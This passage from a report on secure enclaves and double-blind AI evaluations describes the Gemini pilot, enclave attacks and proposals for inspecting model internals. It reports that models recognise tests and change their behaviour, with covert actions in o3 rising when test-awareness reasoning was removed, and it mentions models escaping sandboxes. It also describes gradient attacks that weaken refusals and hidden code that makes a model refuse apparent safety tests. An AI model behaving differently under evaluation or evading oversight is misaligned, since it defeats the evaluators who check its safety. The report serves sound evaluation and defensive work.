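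The sixth step of Attestable Audits would detect some of this. A reply from Opus 4.8 would have the wrong model hash, and a customer could see that the signed prompt differed from the one they had typed. But the filters, standing instructions and any steering would have to be inside the enclave and covered by its attestation, during the test and afterwards. Otherwise a developer could test the model without its filters and sell it with them, and the signature on the weights would still be valid.

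The developer would also have to serve customers from enclaves. At five times the usual price, an evaluator would pay a few dollars, but a developer with millions of customers is unlikely to accept the increase voluntarily. Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle cover just a random sample of replies, which an outsider picks after the developer has sent them. If 1% of replies came from the wrong model, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. For a change that affects 0.03% of replies, the outsider would again need a sample of about 10,000, each with its own slow proof.

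As an easier first step, Forethought suggests that developers publish a "system spec" describing how the whole product behaves, and pledge not to alter answers through undisclosed interventions. Employees would then have clear grounds to report a breach. Forethought admits that such pledges give rather weak protection and should probably lead to outside verification.

Even honest developers change their products often. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 on 12 June because of US export controls and brought it back on 1 July under the same name with a new classifier, which flagged harmless programming requests more often. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena updated Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards on 12 July to count only votes from 1 July onwards. It gave no reason, but a score that mixed votes from before and after the change would have matched neither version. Other evaluators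 could separate their results in the same way if developers announced each filter change with a date and a version number, which would take almost no effort.

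## Google DeepMind's double-blind evaluation of Gemini

The enclave prototype from Schnabl and colleagues ran a small model whose weights anyone could download. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced that it had used an enclave to test a closed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on secret prompts. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the prompts.

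In most tests, the evaluator rather than the developer gives up its secrets. Bucknall and colleagues attribute this to developers' greater bargaining power. Outside evaluation is voluntary, so a developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can decline to be tested. They add that a badly drafted law could reverse the imbalance by forcing developers to open their models in ways that weaken security.

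Questions can also leak when nobody intends to cheat. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of research papers that tested OpenAI's models. In 42% of the papers, the researchers may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 by entering the questions into a service whose terms allowed OpenAI to train on conversations. The survey counted about 4.7 million leaked samples from 263 benchmarks. A developer that wants to exclude such questions from its training data may struggle to recognise them among everything else that users type.

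### Five ways to run a private test

Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft Research India built TRUCE, a platform for private tests. It offers five arrangements, which differ in who has to be honest. The times below are calculated for a test of 1,000 questions, using their measurements for Llama 2 7B, a small open model.

| Arrangement | Who has to be honest | What that party can see | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
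| Developer's API | The developer | The questions | – |
| Open model on the evaluator's machines | The evaluator, who reports the score | Everything | – |
| Neutral third party | The third party | The weights and the questions | 53 seconds |
| Enclave | The hardware's maker and the authors of the software inside | Nothing, if the enclave works | 54 seconds |
| Joint encrypted calculation | Both sides, in following the procedure | The model's architecture | 3.4 hours |

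NIST, which runs a programme for testing models on hidden datasets, is a current example of a neutral third party. The programme's first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*.

The joint encrypted calculation uses secure multi-party computation. The developer's and evaluator's computers exchange random-looking messages and jointly compute the score without either receiving the other's data. No one has to trust a chip maker, but the calculation takes about 230 times as long as an ordinary one, and 1,000 questions would require exchanging roughly 39 terabytes. Both sides also have to know the model's architecture, which developers of closed models usually keep secret.

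The enclave slowed Llama 2 7B by only about 1%. It slowed BERT, a much smaller model, by around 18%, but BERT is so fast that this hardly matters. Rajore and colleagues based their timings for language models on ten samples of 100 tokens each, so the timings are a rough guide to longer tests.

Since the developer can't check hidden questions for mistakes, Rajore and colleagues suggest that an auditor inspect 100 chosen at random. If 5% of the whole set were faulty, the chance that all 100 would look fine is 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6%. The evaluator with 1,000 biology questions would have to show the auditor a tenth of them.

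A dishonest evaluator could still show the auditor good questions and then use bad ones in the test. To prevent this, the evaluator can first publish a cryptographic commitment to the questions, which fixes them without revealing them. The auditor then inspects some of the committed questions, and the enclave later checks that the test uses the same set. This would address a fair complaint developers can make about secret tests, but Google's pilot did not include it.

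### A rehearsal with GPT-2

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, first tried an enclave in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI, now the AI Security Institute). In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues wanted to find out how two organisations would agree on a calculation that used secrets from both.

Both organisations used public substitutes instead of real secrets. GPT-2, an old model, stood in for Anthropic's closed models, and five rows of the biology dataset CAMEL-bio stood in for the institute's questions. Each side's own server held its asset and a mock version with the same format but invented contents. A researcher could write the test code against the mock versions without seeing the originals.

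Both sides then reviewed and signed the code. The enclave, which ran on Microsoft's cloud, received the model and the questions over encrypted connections, ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

With everyone on the same call, writing and approving the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Computer processing took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, so people accounted for about 96% of the time. Participants also found the technical detail hard to follow and asked for something like the lock icon in a web browser, which shows that a connection is secure without displaying the certificates behind it. A test with real secrets would surely take longer to approve, because this one used only five rows of public data, which raise little legal concern.

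The researcher could see GPT-2's whole architecture. This did no harm because the model was public, but Bucknall and colleagues pointed out that the developer of a closed model would have had to reveal its design. They also noted that the method had been used only to run a benchmark, a small part of what evaluators do. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the rehearsal did not achieve the central goal of protecting both organisations' actual secrets.

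### How an enclave protects its user

A computer's operator can normally read anything on it, and can also run a different program from the one a customer ordered and send back false results. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper on the Gemini tests, explains how an enclave guards against both.

The protection starts in the factory, where the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private key from them and uses it to sign statements. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. If the secret numbers leak, none of the later steps give any protection.

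**Memory encryption** keeps the operator from reading the data. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, using a new key that it creates each time the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever goes to disk.

**Measurement** records which software is running. As the machine starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control, from the firmware up to the application. The chip signs a report containing these hashes, called an attestation. The report also contains a public key that the enclave has just created. Users encrypt their data to that key, so another machine that passes on a genuine report can't read the data. Each user also supplies a random number for the report to include, which stops the operator from reusing an old report.

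**Reproducible builds** let an evaluator link a hash to source code. A hash alone shows that the software hasn't changed, but not what it does. If the source code is public and always produces an identical program, the evaluator can build the program on its own computer, compute the hash and compare it with the one in the report. The evaluator may leave this work to someone it trusts, because one honest person who finds a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

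Each user then checks the signature, the random number and the hashes, and sends nothing to the enclave unless everything matches. Outsiders cannot rebuild the lowest layers, such as the processor's microcode, because they are closed, so users have to trust the chip's manufacturer for those layers, as they already do for the signature.

The software itself must also be secure. If the enclave allowed remote logins, an administrator could change the program after the chip had signed the report. The operating system inside an enclave therefore runs with the keyboard, screen and remote login disabled, and its programs can send out little or no data.

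Mistakes at this stage are common enough to worry about. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues in an enclave system that Meta had built for WhatsApp, eight of them severe. In one case the system loaded configuration files after the measurement. A malicious insider at Meta could have used them to run harmful code, and the hashes would still have matched.

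The same weakness applies to an idea in the Gemini paper. Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could help test very capable models, because a model that altered its sandbox would change the hash and halt the machine. But the system they describe measures software as it loads, so it would miss later changes unless something kept measuring. An enclave also wouldn't have closed the internet connections through which models escaped in 2026, since it can run a badly configured sandbox exactly as configured.

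### Two users who don't trust each other

The measures described so far protect a customer from the host. In a double-blind test, two customers share the enclave, and each brings a program. A signed report that the developer's program is running unaltered doesn't protect the evaluator if that program is written to copy the questions.

When the program contains nothing secret, the solution is simple. Trask and colleagues give the example of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them starts an enclave with a published program that accepts two numbers, outputs who has more, deletes everything and shuts down. Both read the program, check the attestation and send in their balances. OpenMined's software, PySyft, likewise prevents the enclave from running any code in an AI test until both sides have accepted it.

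AI tests are harder because the code can be as secret as the data. The program that runs a model reveals its architecture, and the program that scores the replies may reveal the evaluator's method. Each side will want to hide some of its code from the other, even though neither should approve a program it can't read.

Trask and colleagues get around this by breaking the code into small operations. Even a secret model consists largely of ordinary operations from open-source libraries, such as adding or multiplying tables of numbers. The developer and the evaluator agree on an allow-list of operations that can't send data anywhere or leave it where another program could send it. Either side may then hide parts of its code, provided a tool confirms that the hidden parts use only operations on the list. The other side learns that the hidden code can't open a network connection, but not how it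 combines the operations.

The allow-list stops hidden code from sending data out, but not from giving misleading answers. A developer could, for example, use only permitted arithmetic to hide an instruction to refuse any prompt that looks like a safety test. Comparing the enclave's model with the public one would help, and a signed result that identifies the weights could support that comparison.

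### The procedure, step by step

A double-blind test with PySyft has seven steps:

1. The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator gathers its prompts and its own code. They confirm that they want to go ahead.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off, but gets no other special power.
3. Each side asks the enclave for its attestation and checks it.
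4. If the two programs have to fit together closely, each side provides a mock version of its model or test. They can skip this step if the model uses a standard interface.
5. Each side uploads its real assets and its code, with any secret parts hidden.
6. Each side reviews the other's visible code, together with the proof that the hidden parts keep to the allow-list, and gives its approval.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to one side or both, as they chose when they submitted the code.

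If the biology evaluator used this procedure for its 1,000 questions, it would check the attestation in step 3 and upload the questions in step 5. If the attestation failed, it could stop before any question left its machines.

### Testing Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite

Two evaluators used the system. The first was AVERI, a nonprofit whose full name is the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. It took prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the organisation MLCommons. The benchmark has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones for each language, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*

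AVERI's prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed. They covered weapons of mass destruction, explosives, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The people who supplied them worked under strict non-disclosure terms, and MLCommons did not share them widely, even within its own working groups.

Google sent the uncompressed weights to a virtual machine on its own cloud. The machine had an Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the replies, which its staff then graded. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own private prompts, written to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

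The paper doesn't report any scores or the number of prompts. It is therefore evidence that the procedure works with a real closed model, but not that Gemini is safe. It doesn't measure speed either. Trask and colleagues put the slowdown at less than 5%, a figure they take from a 2023 NVIDIA post. That is consistent with the TRUCE measurements and much smaller than the slowdown in the prototype from Schnabl and colleagues, which couldn't use a GPU.

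Size is now a bigger obstacle than speed. A model with a trillion weights, stored as 16-bit numbers, takes up 2,000 gigabytes and would need at least 25 GPUs like the one in the pilot, all protected and connected by encrypted links. Trask and colleagues name this as the next milestone. The report on the 2024 rehearsal had already warned that the timing of messages between GPUs in such a cluster could reveal something about the model.

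Trask and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck, but they don't state how long these steps took for Gemini. If they took weeks, a double-blind test would be of little use to an evaluator such as SecureBio, which had four days with an unreleased model. A standing agreement and pre-approved code could shorten the wait, since most tests of this kind differ only in their prompts.

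### How much the result can reveal

Even a perfect enclave has to release something, and the result may contain information about either side's secrets. Rajore and colleagues define a score as the number of right answers divided by the number of questions. A test with 1,000 questions has 1,001 possible scores, from none right to all right. Anyone who learns the score therefore learns at most

log<sub>2</sub>(1,001) ≈ 9.97 bits,

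which is about as much as the answers to ten yes-or-no questions. An honest score usually contains less. If everyone already knows that the model has an 80% chance on each question, the score provides just under 6 bits on average.

The 10-bit limit holds even if someone rigs the code to leak information through the score. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights contains 128 billion bits, so copying it at 10 bits per test would take nearly 13 billion tests.

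A few bits can still matter. A dishonest developer could hide code that makes the model fail every question if the test contains a particular item, so a score of zero would confirm that the item was there. But the developer would ruin its own score to learn one fact, and the evaluator would notice. More detailed results leak more information. A list of which questions the model got right can contain up to 1,000 bits, and repeated tests add more.

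The Gemini pilot did not have this protection. In the diagram of the method, the enclave returns only aggregate scores to the evaluator, but in the pilot AVERI's staff read the decrypted replies. If an evaluator received 1,000 replies of 2,000 characters each, at 8 bits per character, the replies could carry up to 16 million bits.

This matters more for Google's secrets than for AVERI's. A reply often reveals the question, but Google received neither, according to OpenMined. For Google, genuine model replies reveal no more than an ordinary API would. The danger would be that the evaluator's code, running next to the weights, copied pieces of them into the replies. Sixteen million bits is about 0.01% of the 8-billion-weight model, far too little to steal it, but enough to hold a secret system prompt or a few pages of code. Google's protection against such small leaks was its review of the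 evaluator's code, not the size of the result.

AVERI had good reason to want the replies. Deciding whether a reply is harmful often takes judgement, and a person who reads it can notice that a question was unclear or that the model misunderstood it. AILuminate's official test uses a group of AI models as graders. An evaluator could run such graders inside the enclave and receive only the totals, but then it couldn't catch their mistakes, and the graders would also need room on the protected hardware.

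Joint approval partly makes up for the developer not watching the traffic, because the approved code can cap the number of prompts. But secrecy can make the test worse. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic's reaction to an audit by METR, then part of ARC. After reading the final report, Anthropic realised it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach.

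### When the model's owner is also the host

Trask and colleagues openly describe three ways in which the Gemini tests fell short of their design:

- Google's model software included proprietary code that its engineers could not replace with open-source operations in the time they had. The evaluators could neither inspect all of it nor hold it to an allow-list. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- No outsider could reproduce the enclave's operating system exactly. Google publishes the source code and the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process. But the build uses private signing keys, so an evaluator who compiles the source gets a different result.
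- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

The proprietary code is the most serious of the three. It handles every prompt after the enclave decrypts it, so the evaluators needed some assurance that the code couldn't pass the prompts on. They had partial assurance because the model server communicated through a channel that connects only programs on the same machine. But that is only how the software is meant to communicate, and the allow-list was supposed to show that hidden code couldn't do anything else.

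The other two make a false report harder to detect. An evaluator can compare the hash in the attestation with the one Google has published, but can't rebuild the system to confirm that the software with that hash was built from the public source code. And if Google's service approved an enclave that was running something different, the evaluator would have no independent way to tell.

The roles in the two pilots were quite different:

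| Role | 2024 rehearsal | 2026 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Model's owner | Anthropic, with GPT-2 as a stand-in | Google |
| Host | Microsoft | Google |
| Checking the attestation | Microsoft and NVIDIA | Google, with NVIDIA's software for the GPU |
| Chip makers | AMD and NVIDIA | Intel and NVIDIA |
| Test code hidden from the evaluator | None | Part of Google's model software |

An enclave's guarantee holds only if the host and the hardware's maker don't collude. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the underlying idea as a separation between whoever runs the chip, whoever secures it and whoever controls the data. In the 2024 arrangement, a developer would have needed help from Microsoft, and probably from a chip maker, to get the evaluator's questions.

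When Google both owns the model and runs the cloud, there is one fewer independent party. The company with the most to gain from seeing the questions is also the host that the enclave is supposed to keep out. If everything else worked as designed, Google would still need help from Intel or NVIDIA to see them. But because the code was hidden and Google controlled the attestation, it might not have needed any help. The evaluators were therefore relying mainly on Google's honesty, and much less on the assumption that the parties would not collude.

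The pilot is still useful because much of the worry about leaked questions concerns accidents, and the enclave clearly reduces that risk. Prompts sent through an ordinary API can end up in logs, and someone may later add those logs to training data without knowing what they contain. With the enclave, somebody at Google would have to write concealed code or falsify a report. That would be deliberate misconduct, would probably involve several people, and could do great damage to a company that sells confidential computing to other customers.

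Isaac and colleagues overstate the case when they say that Google cannot see the prompts. Google almost certainly did not see them by accident, but outsiders have to take its word that it did not look on purpose. The evidence also comes from the participants. Half of the technical paper's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, and the rest belong to other organisations that took part. Its first author lists both Google and OpenMined, and OpenMined names Google among the early funders of PySyft. An outside audit, like the one of WhatsApp's system, would be stronger evidence than another statement from a participant.

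### Attacks on the hardware

In 2025 researchers published three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that defeat enclaves on widely used server chips. An attacker needs physical access to the machine to attach a small device between the processor and its memory. The attacks work because the chips always encrypt the same data in the same place to the same result, so an attacker who watches the memory traffic long enough can find patterns and work out secrets.

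Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built their device in *TEE.fail* for less than $1,000 from parts that hobbyists can buy second-hand. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. They extracted an Intel attestation key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully trusted. With that key they could sign false reports, so a computer with no protection could pass as an enclave. They also got ordinary GPU programs to pass NVIDIA's attestation. SecurityWeek reports that this worked because NVIDIA's system relies on the protected virtual machine that the main processor provides.

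This raises a concern about the Gemini design, which combined the same Intel technology, TDX, with an NVIDIA GPU. There is no sign that anyone attacked the pilot. An outsider would first have had to get into one of Google's data centres, but Google's own staff have physical access to the machines.

The chip makers replied that their products do not promise to prevent physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no mitigations. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that the new research does not change the company's earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. These answers are consistent with how both companies designed their server enclaves, which are meant for data centres whose operators provide the physical security. They are less helpful to an evaluator who wants an enclave because it doesn't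 trust the operator.

Some descriptions still overstate the protection enclaves provide. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats a digital asset company's claim that enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access, which the 2025 attacks contradict.

A fix is unlikely soon. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it can't change the memory encryption on existing chips through an update. An older Intel design for personal computers resisted this kind of attack, but Intel discontinued it, partly because of its performance. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on defences, concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic as of 2026.

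An operator may also learn something without touching the hardware. AMD's *TDXRay* summarises research in which software on the host tracked which parts of memory programs on protected Intel machines used and when, which can give clues about the data. AMD regards such techniques as already known and outside the threat model of its own enclaves, and it advises programmers to write code whose behaviour doesn't depend on the secrets it handles.

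Some users of enclaves now demand proof that a chip is in a reputable data centre, or accept only specific processors they know are in secure places. This helps customers who fear that an unknown operator is running the machine somewhere insecure. But for an evaluator testing Gemini, proof that the chip is in Google's data centre only confirms that the model's owner has physical access to it.

The most useful change for the next test would be to run the enclave on the cloud of a company with no stake in the result. Google would then need that company's help to attack it. The evaluator could also choose an independent service to verify the attestation, which the 2024 rehearsal's organisers said anyone could run. Google would have to put its weights on another company's machines and rely on the enclave to protect them. If Google considers that too risky, evaluators should be equally cautious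 about sending their questions to an enclave in Google's own data centre.

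## Proposals for inspecting a model's internals without taking its weights

The evaluators in the Gemini pilot used the enclave only to send prompts and get replies. The same machine could also record what happens inside the model as it answers. Several researchers have proposed giving evaluators these recordings while the weights stay in the enclave.

### What a list of answers can miss

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that a finite set of prompts can show that a model has a fault but can't, without further assumptions, show that a fault is absent. For example, if a model misbehaves on one prompt in a million, a test of 1,000 random prompts has about a 0.1% chance of including one of those prompts. Most later proposals start from this argument.

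An evaluator who can see a model's gradients can use them to search for faults. A gradient shows how a small change to each part of the input would affect the output, so a program can repeatedly alter a prompt in ways that weaken the model's refusals. Some of the most effective attacks on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 2 used prompts found by searching open models this way. Evaluators can therefore reuse such prompts without seeing a closed model's internals, but Casper and colleagues consider this an indirect and often inefficient substitute.

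Activations, the numbers a model computes internally, can also help an evaluator test whether the model panders to its users' politics. An evaluator that sees only answers can only collect examples and look for a pattern. Access to activations lets it train a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict from the activations whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no probe can do this, the model is probably not adjusting its answers to the user's politics. A successful probe is weaker evidence of pandering, because the model may represent the user's politics without using that information in its answers.

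Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, which covers source code, training data, methods and the results of the developer's own tests. An auditor can't tell from the weights whether a developer ignored a warning during training.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as the minimum an audit needs, because it works on any type of model, avoids some of the risks of deeper access, and gives results that are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. The last claim is less credible now than it was in 2024, because it assumes that a model behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test.

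### When the model recognises the test

According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, frontier models can already tell tests from real use with high reliability. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, argues that evaluators should now assume models are always doing this and that it affects every black-box result.

The best evidence that a model's belief that it is being tested changes its behaviour comes from an experiment by Apollo and OpenAI on the o3 model. When the researchers removed passages in which o3 reasoned that it was in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary API doesn't allow this experiment, but the experiment only requires permission to edit the model's written reasoning, so it doesn't justify access to activations.

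The argument for inspecting activations depends on models recognising a test without writing that they have. Anthropic looked for this in Claude Mythos Preview with probes and a tool that puts activations into words. It found that the model recognised a test without saying so 6.5% of the time, and said so 0.8% of the time. At those rates, an evaluator who read only the model's reasoning on 1,000 questions would notice about 8 cases and miss about 65.

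The 6.5% figure depends on the probe's accuracy, however. A probe that caught every real case but also wrongly flagged 5% of the others would give a figure of 6.5% when the true rate was about 1.6%. Another Anthropic method, which translates activations into sentences, found signs of unspoken awareness 16% of the time. Outside evaluators would need access to the activations to check any of these figures.

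Apollo Research asks for access to the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and activations. If a developer can suppress a model's awareness of tests by steering it (changing its activations), Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do so too. Apollo tests models for a living and would benefit from better access, but its request is modest. Outside evaluators would get the same access as the developer's own testers, unless the developer could show that the evaluators didn't need it or could do equally good tests without it.

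### Why developers refuse

Developers worry about revealing small details as well as losing the weights or the architecture. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) write in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, a post from the enclave company Tinfoil, that even the size of the weights or of the software that runs them can be highly sensitive. A rival who knew the size could estimate what each reply costs to produce.

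Casper and colleagues also say that companies have strong incentives to limit auditors' access unless the law requires otherwise. They point out that while lobbying the European Union in 2021, Google claimed there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code. They call this claim unsubstantiated.

They add that employees may be a greater danger than auditors, because developers regularly hire researchers from competitors. That is a fair point about know-how, but an evaluator, unlike an employee, may test several rivals' models in the same month.

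Casper and colleagues propose a compromise called "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can run any analysis on the model but can't copy its parameters. A simple ban on sharing weights would be the wrong rule, because a small subset of the weights is probably harmless, while some combinations of weights and activations could let an outsider reconstruct the model. They therefore suggest a procedure for developers to object to particular requests and have the dispute settled.

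### A glass box with a guarded exit

In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examine how to secure external evaluators' access to a model's internals. They sort possible attackers by capacity and intent, since a careless evaluator and a foreign intelligence service require different defences. They also compare work on the developer's premises with remote work, and recommend several layers of safeguards, including a limit on how fast data can leave.

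*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), proposes a "de facto glass-box" with three parts. An enclave holds the model, an Evaluation Instrumentation Interface gives evaluators measurements of the model's internals without revealing the raw parameters, and a controlled exit limits how much an evaluator could extract.

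The evaluator with 1,000 biology questions could use such a system like this:

1. The developer loads the weights into the enclave and the evaluator loads its questions, after both have checked the attestation.
2. The evaluator chooses measurements from an agreed menu.
3. The model answers the questions while the interface takes the measurements and analyses them inside the enclave.
4. A program at the exit checks the format and size of the results, adds them to a running total and either releases them or holds them for a person to review.

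Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank where Tlaie worked, has described a similar architecture. McCann-Sayles and Verma list four kinds of measurement that it would allow:

- **Activation capture** records the numbers inside the model as it processes each token.
- **Steering** changes those numbers during a run, for example to suppress the model's awareness of a test.
- **Expert-routing analysis** shows which of a model's specialised parts, called experts, handle a given input.
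- **Input gradients** show which parts of a prompt most affect the reply.

### Who could cheat, and who houses the machines

The ICML paper includes a formal threat model, which means an exact statement of what attackers can do and what counts as success. For a dishonest evaluator, or a thief with its login, the core of such a model can be quite simple. Let B be the number of bits that may leave the enclave each day, T the number of days, and L(S) the length in bits of the shortest description of a secret S, given what the attacker already knows. If

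B × T < L(S),

the attacker can't get the whole secret out, except by guessing the rest, whatever code they run inside. If B × T is larger than L(S), the limit guarantees nothing, and the developer has to rely on checks of what the results contain.

A dishonest developer could load a different model, but a hash of the weights would reveal this if someone later compared it with a hash of the released version. The developer could also train a model to look good on the measurements in the menu, which a hash would not reveal. A published, standard menu makes such training easier. Evaluators could keep their probes secret, as they do with their questions, or hold some back for a surprise check.

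The choice of host matters here too, because enclaves don't reliably resist physical attacks, a weakness that *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) traces to the pursuit of very low overhead. The ICML paper describes three hosting arrangements that distribute trust differently, in the hope of persuading as many developers as possible to take part. In principle, at least four kinds of organisation could be the host:

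| Host | What the developer has to accept | What the evaluator has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Little new risk to the weights | The party it is testing could attack the machines |
| Cloud company | The company protects the weights from its own staff and from intruders | The company doesn't help the developer |
| Evaluator | An outsider has physical access to machines holding the weights | Little new risk to the questions, but a large security bill |
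| Public body | Its security is good enough to keep out foreign spies | It resists pressure from the developer |

Hosting by the developer will attract the most developers but give evaluators the weakest protection. Hosting by a cloud company looks like the best compromise, especially for developers that already use one to run their models. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) reports that OpenAI is working with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon, to bring enclaves into everyday use. But Microsoft and Amazon have invested heavily in those developers, so an evaluator might prefer a different host.

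### A budget of one gigabyte a day

Suppose a model has a trillion weights of one byte each, or 1 terabyte, and at most 1 gigabyte of data can leave the system each day. Copying the weights out would take 1,000 days, by which time the model would probably be obsolete. In a four-week test, a thief could take at most 28 gigabytes, or 2.8% of the model.

A thief willing to accept a less accurate copy could compress the weights to four bits each and finish in 500 days. The limit also has to apply to all access to the model combined. If ten evaluators each had a separate one-gigabyte limit, someone who stole all ten logins could copy the full weights in 100 days.

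Raw activations use up this budget very quickly. If one layer of the model produces 16,384 numbers of two bytes each for every token, a million tokens come to

16,384 × 2 × 1,000,000 ≈ 33 billion bytes,

or 33 gigabytes. That is 33 days' allowance for a single layer. Readings from 100 such layers would take up 3.3 terabytes, more than three times as much as the weights themselves.

The evaluator therefore has to analyse the readings inside the enclave. A simple probe multiplies each of the 16,384 numbers by a coefficient and adds the results into one score per token. At two bytes per score, a million tokens need only 2 megabytes.

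Keeping raw activations inside also makes it harder to reconstruct the weights. Much of a layer's computation is multiplying a list of numbers x by a table of weights W to get a new list, y = Wx. If W has 16,384 rows and columns, an attacker who has collected x and y for 16,384 sufficiently different tokens can solve for W. Those readings would take up about 1.07 gigabytes, compared with 0.27 gigabytes for W itself at one byte per weight, so the size limit works at least as well against this method as against direct copying. A filter that only checked for pieces of the weight files would not detect the readings.

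The size limit does not protect the architecture. A description of the number of layers, their width, the number of experts and the way they connect might fit in 4 kilobytes. At one gigabyte a day, or about 11.6 kilobytes a second, someone could extract that description in roughly a third of a second. If the limit were cut to 1 megabyte a day, stealing the weights would take about 2,700 years, but the description would still fit into each day's allowance 250 times. The lower limit would also mean that releasing the scores from a million tokens took two days.

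To protect the architecture, the developer has to limit what the results reveal. The exit could accept only fixed formats, such as one rounded score per question, and not free text. An evaluator who brings its own probe must know how many coefficients to include, which is the width of the layer. The interface could avoid disclosing this by training the probe inside the enclave on examples the evaluator has labelled. A table of expert routing could also reveal how many experts the model has, so the interface might have to report only whether two groups of questions use different experts.

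Such restrictions reduce the leak but don't stop it, because someone could still hide a few bits in the scores. Trask and colleagues leave software for masking a model's architecture to future work.

### What has been built so far

In June 2026 Tinfoil reported a working demonstration with Pour Demain. They ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs, and read its activations with *vLLM-Lens*, an open-source tool from the UK's AISI. A year earlier, Tlaie and Farrell had doubted that enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. The demonstration also included a version of Pour Demain's access controls.

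The main overhead figure was 33–38% extra time, most of which comes from how vLLM-Lens works. A GPU normally waits for the main processor to send it hundreds of instructions for each token. To save time, the software that runs the model records the sequence once and then replays it with a single instruction. vLLM-Lens copies the activations with small pieces of code that run between the layers, and a replay would skip them. The tool therefore turns the recording off, and in an enclave each instruction then has to cross an encrypted link separately.

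| Set-up | Without enclave | With enclave | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Recording off | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Recording off, reading activations | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

For GLM-5.1 itself, McCann-Sayles and Verma report an enclave overhead of 6.7% for normal running and 33.4% with the tool, compared with the same slow set-up outside an enclave. Reading activations in an enclave took nearly five times as long as normal running without one (2.168 / 0.445 ≈ 4.9). Tinfoil expects some improvement from turning off the recording only for the layers under study, but nobody has reported doing this yet.

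OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026), an announcement of a November meeting in Brussels, gives an overhead of 5–7% for a model of the same size. That matches Tinfoil's figure for running a model normally, so an evaluator who wants to see the model's internals shouldn't base plans on it.

The demonstration also had no secret to protect, because GLM-5.1's weights are public and its licence lets anyone use it, as SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.1* notes. A useful next experiment would be to hide an invented secret in the model's files and pay a team of hackers to try to get it past the exit controls.

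The ICML paper calls the enclave technology production-ready, but describes the measurement layer as a design that still needs implementation and testing. The claim about enclaves seems optimistic. *AI Security Priorities* calls the gap between demonstrations of enclaves and production systems "substantial". ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, says in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications, although it still adds a significant layer of defence. ANSSI also warns that the technology cannot secure an entire system on its own.

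The ICML paper recommends a pilot facility of limited scope. *A Blueprint for a Secure EU AI Audit Ecosystem* similarly proposes starting with voluntary pilots and making audits compulsory only once they have proved feasible. In November the European pilot was still a proposal. Tlaie, who now leads OpenMined's work on AI audits, was due to speak at the Brussels meeting.

### Which tests fit inside the limits

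An evaluator can still run a test under these limits if it knows beforehand what it wants to measure and can express the result in a small amount of data. The table applies the allowance of 1 GB a day to the same imaginary model.

| What leaves the enclave | Size | Time at 1 GB a day |
|---|---|---|
| One probe score for each of 1,000 questions | 2 KB | Under a second |
| 100 prompts that defeat the safeguards, 200 characters each | 20 KB | 2 seconds |
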